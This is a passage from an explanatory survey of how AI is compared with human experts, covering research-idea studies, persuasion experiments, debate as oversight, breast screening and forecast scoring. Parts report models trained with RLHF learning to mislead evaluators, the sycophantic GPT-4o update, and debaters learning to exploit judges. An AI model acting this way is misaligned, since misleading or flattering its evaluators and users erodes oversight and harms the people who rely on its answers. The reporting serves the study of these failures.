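Reviews are supposed to improve papers, but neither study measured whether they did, as King and Worthington acknowledge. A study could randomly assign authors an AI or a human review and have specialists compare the revised papers blind, though these specialists would have the same limits as other expert judges. Researchers have at least tested some research ideas by carrying them out.

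The available evidence on usefulness is indirect and mixed. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to a 2026 machine-learning conference. In it, 35% said that Google's reviewing tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments. These are self-reports, with no human review for comparison. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) describes a study in which the editors of the journal *Organization Science* found that reviews written partly with AI were harder to read and to act on. But the reviewers had chosen to use AI, perhaps to save effort, so their reviews are a poor guide to what a strong model can do with careful instructions.

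Neither study tested whether AI reviewers recognise unusual work. Times Higher Education quotes King and Worthington's warning that AI tends towards "conventional, orthodox, and majoritarian ideas" and could make science more uniform. The overlap between AI reviews makes this worry more credible, because an idea that one model rates poorly may get the same response from the next. Human reviewers also resist unorthodox findings, so the question is whether AI or human reviewers do so more. The *Nature* study could not have answered this because its sample of 82 accepted papers included none that those journals' reviewers had rejected and that later proved important.

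## Research ideas rated before and after they were carried out

Carrying out a research idea can show whether the experts who rated it were right. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University did this in two studies on natural language processing. In the first, experts rated a model's ideas as more novel than other experts' ideas. In the second, researchers spent about 100 hours carrying out each of 43 ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

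### Rating the proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers. Of these, 49 each wrote up an idea for a new way of prompting language models, and 79 reviewed ideas blind, writing 298 reviews in total. Twenty-four researchers did both.

The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looked up related papers and then generated 4,000 ideas on each topic. Only about 200 per topic were distinct. The model ranked these by comparing them in pairs. Its top picks formed one group, and Si chose the best ideas himself for another.

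The experts picked their topics from a list of seven, including safety and coding, and the team matched each expert's idea with an AI idea on the same topic. All proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small test, experts could then tell the AI proposals from the human ones only half the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words to the experts' 902.

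The table shows the average scores per idea, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Score | Experts' ideas | AI ideas, model's picks | AI ideas, Si's picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

The lead on novelty was statistically significant for both groups of AI ideas, whether the team counted by review, by idea or by reviewer.

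The reviewers often disagreed about which ideas were good. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half and used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half sorted those ideas the same way in 56.1% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR reached 71.9%. But random disagreement can't explain the model's lead, so many reviewers must have seen something in the AI proposals that they took for novelty.

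Even at face value, this result did not show that the model surpassed the top experts. Most of the writers (37 of 49) came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. The model's entries were the best of about 200.

### The same ideas after about 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, 24 from the model and 19 from experts. The researchers chose their preferred topics and received a random, anonymous idea within them. They could adjust the experiments but not the core method. They worked for 103 hours on average, and each handed in code and a short paper. A panel of 58 experts, from much the same population as the first panel, then wrote 181 blind reviews.

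| Score | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Change | Experts' ideas before | Experts' ideas after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

After the ideas were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. On effectiveness, the AI ideas went from 1.17 points ahead to 0.66 points behind.

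The experts' final lead is not significant on any score if each idea counts once. It is significant on every score except novelty if each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent, so counting by idea is safer. The study therefore shows that the AI's lead disappeared, but not that the experts' ideas were better. Neither group did well, since even an overall score of 4 meant rejection from a major conference.

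### What a proposal could not show

The first reviewers read about experiments that had not been run, and some assumed they would succeed. One wrote that an idea would deserve publication if its experiments showed significant gains. After the projects were finished, almost all reviewers considered how well the method had performed. For example, one AI method for making models more empathetic did not clearly beat a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also noticed methods that were expensive to run and papers that compared their method only with the simplest alternatives.

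Reviewers gave some proposals credit for plans that were later changed or could not be carried out. One AI-generated idea, about adapting a model to different cultures, included having native speakers rate the outputs, which a first-round reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer called this a weakness. Another AI-generated proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. An attentive reader of the proposal could have discovered this, but only the person carrying it out had to look for the data.

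Rating ideas by their value if they work can reverse their ranking. Suppose a bold idea would score 8 if it worked and 2 if it failed, while a modest one would score 6 if it worked and 3 if it failed. A panel that assumes success prefers the bold idea. But if the bold idea has a 20% chance of working and the modest one 60%, their average scores after execution are 3.2 and 4.8. Assuming success can't be the whole explanation, because the first panel also rated how effective it expected each method to be, and it overrated the AI ideas on that measure too.

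The panel's effectiveness scores for the experts' ideas hardly changed after the ideas were carried out, so the panel was not too optimistic about ideas in general. One plausible reason it overrated the model's ideas is that a person who writes a detailed, confident plan has usually run similar experiments, while a model can write such a plan without that experience.

The AI ideas also lost a point on novelty, which results shouldn't affect. Poor results may have led the reviewers to rate everything else lower, or the first panel may have missed earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, found some evidence that reviewers miss earlier work. They asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents, 36 of them newly generated with a slightly modified version of Si and colleagues' system. The experts judged that 24% copied or borrowed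 heavily from earlier papers, counting only cases that the earlier papers' authors confirmed. These included two of the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. But nobody searched human proposals in the same way, so the figure does not show that the model borrowed more than researchers do.

### Other explanations for the fall

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) interprets the two studies as showing that the gap comes from the ideas and the judge, not from changes made during execution. The evidence supports ruling out the changes as the cause. Researchers made an average of 3.1 changes per AI idea and 2.9 per expert idea, all to experimental details. They dropped a planned human evaluation from six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas did not alter the conclusions.

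Effort probably doesn't explain much either. The researchers who carried out AI ideas worked fewer hours (94 on average, compared with 113) but knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers gave the two groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same for faithfulness to the original idea.

Chance is a stronger alternative explanation. Among all the ideas in the first study, the AI's lead on expected effectiveness was only 0.38 points for the ideas the model picked and 0.47 for those Si picked. Among the 43 ideas that researchers carried out, it was 1.17. So the first panel had rated the AI ideas in the second study unusually well compared with the experts' ideas. If the extra lead was luck, it would probably have disappeared if a new panel had rated the same proposals, even without seeing any results. Luck could therefore account for up to 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which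 the AI ideas fell further than the experts' ideas on effectiveness. It doesn't help explain the fall in novelty, because the AI's lead on novelty was about the same in both sets.

The judges on the second panel were also experts, no more skilled than the first, and the main difference was that they could read the results. In the translation studies, the judges who overturned the parity claim had more skill as well as more context. Reading the results matters most for rating effectiveness, because that scale measured whether the method had beaten established alternatives, which the experiments could largely settle. Excitement remained a matter of opinion, and experts who fail to appreciate an idea could underrate it both before and after it was carried out. A hundred hours may also be too little to show the value of an unusual idea, so the second study could have missed some real superiority.

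The two studies show that the first panel's preference was not good evidence that the AI ideas would work better. The AI ideas' apparent advantage in expected effectiveness looks like a case of false superiority. We know less about how well the panel judged individual ideas. The correlations between an idea's scores before and after execution ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, so ideas rated highly beforehand did hardly any better than others. But with only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

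### Newer models

The two studies used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date, so they don't show how current models' ideas would fare. Several studies from 2026 address part of the same question, but none collected expert ratings of ideas from both people and a model and then carried out those ideas.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) had human-written and AI-written research proposals rated but did not carry them out. A human panel scored the human-written proposal higher in five of eight projects, while AI reviewers preferred the AI-written one in all eight. Without results, we can't tell whether the human panel or the AI reviewers were right.

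Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, replaced the second panel with measurements. Models turned their ideas into code, ran the experiments and used the scores to propose better ideas. One task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. The best AI method reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford graduate course. The other task was to speed up the training of a small language model. The best AI method cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human method, from a public leaderboard where specialists compete, took 2.1 minutes.

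Even measured results depend on who carries out the idea. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when it wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. *Scientist World* (2026) avoids this problem by having one model carry out every idea, but it compares only versions of an AI idea generator, with no human ideas.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared AI ideas with human ones. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce faults such as deception in small language models. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of these faults, and the team carried out the proposals. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, which developed Claude and employs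 some of the team, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20%.

These results don't depend on a panel's taste, but the conditions favoured the agents. They could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the researchers had one attempt. This was a large advantage because a method scored zero overall unless it improved every one of a fault's three to five benchmarks, and an agent could see which benchmark had failed and fix the problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each AI figure is the best of about 150 attempts and therefore somewhat inflated, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison with people.

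Many research questions have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

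The agents did all the engineering without help, and the authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents later dropped their more ambitious hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and never started again from scratch. One agent, assigned to find a way to detect when a model is given data unlike its training data, made several unsuccessful attempts and then argued that the model's internal signals could not be used for this. Each agent's own AI reviewer rejected every draft, although an outside AI tool recommended accepting early ones. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. An expert who saw only the initial hypotheses might have rated these projects well, as the first Stanford panel did with its AI proposals.

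In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-generated research trailed human work by 2.23 standard deviations on the quality of ideas and by 0.90 on execution.

Kirgis and colleagues' graders knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But their main objections don't depend on loyalty to their own approach. Anyone can see that a few failed attempts don't prove a method impossible. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems. The study's larger gaps are that it covers only two questions and has no human comparison. The graders had months to do their own research, and nobody knows how they would have graded a paper that a good researcher produced in six days.

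Claude Opus 4.8 thus beat researchers' single attempts when benchmark scores showed whether each change had helped, and failed when it had to decide what would count as a good answer. Because experts replaced benchmarks as the judges when the task changed, these two studies can't fully separate a weakness in the model from the effect of a stricter standard. The authors' specific criticisms suggest that most of the difference came from a weakness in the model.

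## Persuasion measured by its effect on listeners

When a task is meant to change people's minds, researchers can measure success by asking those people what they think. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare AI models with laypeople, championship debaters and professional fundraisers. Across four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, the models were on average more persuasive than every group of people they faced.

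### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

In the first three experiments, each listener rated a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or admitting more immigrants, on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. The listener then chatted by text with a randomly assigned person or model, and was not told which it was. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, the listener rated the policy again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how much more the listeners agreed with the policy than the control group did, after adjusting for their earlier views and the issue.

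The weakest group of persuaders was a representative sample of British online workers. A second group came from roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 entrants in a four-round tournament. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had three weeks' notice, voted on which policies the study would use, and did about eight hours of paid research. They could win up to £1,000 and also earned about £8.50 per conversation, depending on how well they did relative to the AI. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

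| Persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the leads are statistically significant. The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the second experiment only. By the same method, the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.

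Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, and see both how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on listeners rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

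### An AI that had to write like a person

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, which averaged 54 words. The models began replying in under a second and averaged 294 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a constrained AI that waited about 92 seconds and aimed for about 51 words. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so each day the researchers set a new target:

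new target = (E − pM)/(1 − p),

where E is the average length they wanted, p is the share of conversations already collected and M is the model's average length so far. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, its target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words.

The constrained AI did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a 95% range from −1.7 to 1.6. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Groups that made more such claims generally persuaded more, so the researchers think the unconstrained AI won mainly by supplying more information. This is plausible, although the constraint also changed the waiting time.

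The models were therefore more persuasive in a text chat, where speed is a legitimate advantage, but there is no evidence that they made better use of the same number of words. Their lead might shrink in a spoken conversation, because people speak several times faster than the debaters wrote (about 34 words per minute), while an AI can't speak much faster than a listener can follow. The researchers cite evidence that political videos persuade only slightly better than text, but that doesn't show how a faster exchange would affect the two sides.

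The chat software may also have made people less persuasive. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, both of which campaigners can do in an ordinary messaging app. Canvassers normally work face to face, where rapport may help them more.

### Whether anyone matched the AI

The experiments didn't need an expert judge because listeners only reported their own opinions and didn't have to know which arguments were good. The scale also had plenty of room above the best human score. A persuader can therefore be far better than anyone in the audience and still get full credit, which avoids the main difficulty with having grandmasters grade a chess engine's moves.

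To compare the AI with the best individuals, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately. None of the 318 estimates, which count the coached debaters twice, exceeded the AI's 13.9 points in the first two experiments, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9. But each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, and the estimation method pulls uncertain scores towards the group's average, so it could have hidden an outstanding individual. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were as persuasive as the AI.

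The small differences between people are better evidence. After allowing for chance, persuaders' effects within a group had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If their abilities were roughly normally distributed, a coached debater as good as the AI would be about six standard deviations above average, so the study probably did not overlook a participant as good as the AI.

It is less certain that the participants included the best persuaders. Debaters train to win over competition judges, which isn't the same as changing a stranger's mind. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussions as an example of peak human ability, and nobody has compared an AI with him in that setting. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including building relationships and influencing the public, and estimates that AI is still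 between the median person and the median professional, mostly because AI persuasion seems to have had little influence outside experiments.

However, a model's weak influence in the world is poor evidence that it is unpersuasive. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that the difficult part is getting people's attention. Hackenburg's participants were paid to listen, so the models could be better than professionals in a conversation and still have little effect on an election.

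### Real donations

The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of stated opinions. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude increased average donations by 17.2 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers increased them by 6.4 pence.

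The June 2026 version of the paper describes the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and a revised version gives more than three times. The AI's lead is well established, with a 95% range of 6.4 to 15.1 pence in the June version. The ratio is much less certain because the canvassers' effect could have been from almost nothing to 12.8 pence. Linch also objects that people may decide differently about larger gifts than about fractions of a pound.

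In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the listeners again, typically ten months after the conversation in the first two experiments and about five months after it in the others. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The human persuaders' effects had also shrunk substantially. The experiments therefore show that the AI was better than the human persuaders at changing people's minds during a conversation, but that most of its effect did not last.

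### When the listener is grading the answer

An evaluator is also a listener, so a physician or lawyer judging an answer can be persuaded that it is right. A model can therefore raise its ratings by becoming more convincing without becoming more correct.

Persuasive answers need not be accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models made more accurate claims than people on average, while others made far less accurate ones. Listeners failed to spot the inaccurate claims. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian report on a Bloomberg column, describes an earlier study of 19 models. In that study, telling models to pack in information made them more persuasive but reduced the accuracy of GPT-4's claims from 78% to 62%.

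To see how this affects an evaluation, let a be the share of a model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that evaluators accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

approval rate = at + (1 − a)f.

Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and a model 70%, and evaluators accept 90% of right answers from either. If they accept 30% of the expert's wrong answers but 65% of the model's, they approve 78% of the expert's answers overall and 82.5% of the model's, so the model falsely appears superior.

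*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) showed that ordinary training can make wrong answers more acceptable. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a separate model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

The researchers used two tasks with known solutions. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to read the material and decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a computer program, and ten engineering and computer-science students had ten minutes to test it.

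For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who had usually written only two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
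| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After the first kind of training, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers, more than the 50% expected from guessing. The trained models had become better at inventing or selecting evidence and at arguing consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

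When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, not training in general. The evaluators also worked at least as hard on the trained models' answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

The time limits restrict what the study shows. For the reading task, the people who established the correct answers had unlimited time, while the evaluators had three minutes and used all of it. The evaluators were competent but not top experts, and the study didn't test how the results would change with more skilled ones. The models were small and are now long out of date. The experiment is therefore evidence that training can produce persuasive mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often current models mislead specialists who have several hours.

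Specialists' ratings deserve some of the same suspicion when a company has trained its model on feedback from similar specialists. Checks for style, such as those in the study of law professors, would not catch a well-made argument for the wrong conclusion.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Approval from many users can mislead a developer, as an update to GPT-4o showed in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered ChatGPT users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it.

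OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong. As with the professional translators, a few skilled judges had noticed something that a larger, less skilled group missed.

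It isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the new reward. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause it and that user ratings had probably amplified it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Users may also have known they were being flattered and enjoyed it, whereas Wen's evaluators were trying to find the right answer. A subtle legal or medical mistake that convinces specialists could go unnoticed for much longer than flattery, which is fairly easy to recognise once people look for it.

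### Letting models argue against each other

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to help a judge supervise a more capable model. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and the judge decides between them. Neither should win just by being more fluent, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with people judging claims on topics outside their expertise, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two claims before and after a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who defended either the right or the wrong claim, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

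The low starting point may explain part of the gain from debate. Even if debate had only confused the judges into guessing, their accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to about 50%. The final figure matches 53 correct choices out of 92, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%. The judges moved toward the correct answers, but the data don't firmly establish that they ended up better than guessing. The group with a single adviser started near 50%, so confusion could not have raised its accuracy.

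Panels did somewhat better. Weighted votes raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Carro and colleagues found the opposite in more diverse panels.

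Debate also seems to help more when the debaters know something that the judge does not. In earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat advice from a single model when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without a hidden text, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A model that had surpassed the experts would know more than its judges, but they might not be able to check its claims the way they could check a quotation from a text.

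Debate may also look more useful than it is because researchers often compare it with a single adviser that must defend the wrong answer half the time. A good model choosing its own answer would be right much more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used such a model as the more realistic comparison in two studies and found no overall advantage from giving human judges extra help. It also reported that no published method was known to have beaten simply consulting a modern frontier model.

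Debate may also become less reliable as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments with four oversight games. Debate did best at a fixed gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Training on a judge's verdicts can make this worse. In one study that Carro and colleagues cite, debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

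## Breast screening and forecasting judged by later events

Outcome resolution scores judgements against later events, which a persuasive answer can't change even if it wins over a judge. Researchers have used this method to compare AI with experts in breast screening and forecasting, although later events settle less than one might expect.

### Cancers that screening missed

In breast screening, radiologists read X-ray images (mammograms) of women without symptoms and call back those whose images look suspicious. A cancer that screening misses counts as an interval cancer if doctors diagnose it before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one.

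Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and ten have cancer. Radiologists call back seven of the ten and nobody else. Software flags the same seven, plus two of the three the radiologists missed and 20 healthy women.

| Reference standard | Radiologists found | Software found | Software's false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists' reading | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 22 |
| Biopsy or later diagnosis | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 20 |

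The two additional cancers count as false alarms if the standard is the radiologists' reading, but as correct detections if it is a biopsy (a laboratory test of the tissue) or a later diagnosis.

In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran software on the earlier screening images of 429 women in southern Sweden who were later diagnosed with interval cancer. The software gave each woman a risk score from 1 to 10. Two experienced radiologists then reviewed the images to judge whether the cancer had been visible and whether the software had marked the right place.

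The review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises the results. The software gave its top score to 143 of the women, all of whom would have counted as false alarms judged by the original reading. It located the cancer correctly in 83 of these cases, so screening might have caught 19.3% of the 429 cancers with its help. That share fell to 11.2% with a stricter threshold that would call back 4% of women, and to 4.7% with one that would call back 1%.

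This shows that the software could find cancers that radiologists had missed, but not that it was better than they were. The study included only cancers missed at screening, so the original readers scored zero and almost any second reader would have done better. A fair comparison would also include the cancers that radiologists found and the software would have missed. The sample also had no healthy women, so the study could not measure false alarms.

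The two radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 47 of the 143 images with the top score, even though they knew that cancer had followed. The software may have responded to something too faint for people to see, or it may have given a high score for an unrelated reason. Radiologists can't easily tell which, because they can confirm a mark only where they can see something themselves. This limit often matters. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined images from 119 Swiss interval cancers and found no visible signs in 82.

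*Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* partly avoids this limit by comparing each woman's two breasts. It covers 116,495 Norwegian women who attended at least three consecutive screening rounds. Among women whose cancer was eventually detected by screening, the average AI score of the affected breast rose from 19.2 to 30.8 and then 82.7 over three rounds, while the other breast's fell from 9.5 to 8.2 and then 5.0. Age and general health can't explain a difference between two breasts of the same woman, so the software was probably responding to early signs of the disease. But scores varied widely (the affected breast's first-round scores had a standard deviation of 28.6), so a raised score was weak evidence about any one woman.

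A correct warning can also rest on the wrong evidence. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers in women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips. The software had given ten of them an intermediate or high score, but in seven of those ten it had marked a different part of the breast. It was therefore right ten times if judged on whether the woman had cancer, but only three times if it also had to mark the cancer's location.

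### The Swedish screening trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that tested whether AI helps radiologists in practice. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them detect suspicious areas.

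The table combines these results with detection rates from the review of clinical AI in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are cleared.

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
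| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase the rate of interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with standard reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore met the criterion, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers. AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

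MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. Because people made the decisions in both groups, the trial can't show how the software would have done alone. The control group used ordinary double reading, by radiologists who weren't chosen for being the best in Sweden.

### Harmless cancers and untried treatments

The higher sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, since interval cancers fell only slightly. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. Yet doctors found about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other, including interval cancers. Chance may account for some of this difference. The rest would be cancers that would otherwise have surfaced after the follow-up ended, or that would never have harmed anyone.

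Detecting harmless cancers, which doctors call overdiagnosis, raises sensitivity like any other detection. If all 1.4 additional cancers per 1,000 had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 78% (6.4/8.16) without helping any women. The trial offers some evidence against this extreme case, because sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those that hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue. But Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

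The same doubt applies to software that helps doctors find growths in the bowel. In a 685-patient trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors using it found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. Most of the additional growths were small, and the trial didn't measure how many patients later developed cancer.

Recorded outcomes also depend on who gets a biopsy. If software flags a spot and the radiologist dismisses it, the patient usually doesn't get one. A slow-growing cancer there may not appear within two years, and the software's correct warning would then be counted as a false alarm. Biopsies of a random sample of dismissed spots would show how often this happens, but most of the women biopsied would be healthy and wouldn't need the procedure.

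Treatment leaves a larger gap in the evidence, because doctors see the result only of the treatment they give. Suppose a model recommends a drug for 100 patients. Doctors agree in 70 cases, and the drug works for 60% of those patients. In the other 30, the model uses a pattern that the doctors have missed, and the drug would work for 90%, but nobody prescribes it. The records show a success rate of 60%, although following every recommendation would have achieved 69%, because they lack the drug's results for the patients about whom the model was right and the doctors were wrong. A trial that follows the model's advice for randomly chosen patients would reveal the difference, if an ethics committee allowed doctors to give treatments they consider wrong.

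### How to score a probability

Forecasters give a probability for an event, and time settles whether it happens. The Brier score measures the error as (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast of 80%, the two possible scores are:

- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- The event doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

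Forecasters do best on this score by reporting what they believe. If an event has probability q and a forecaster reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the second is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. On events with a true probability of 70%, even a perfect forecaster would average 0.21. Nobody knows how large the second term is for a real set of questions, so we can't tell from the best human score how much improvement is possible.

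### AI systems and the best human forecasters

The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. It uses market questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, and dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics.

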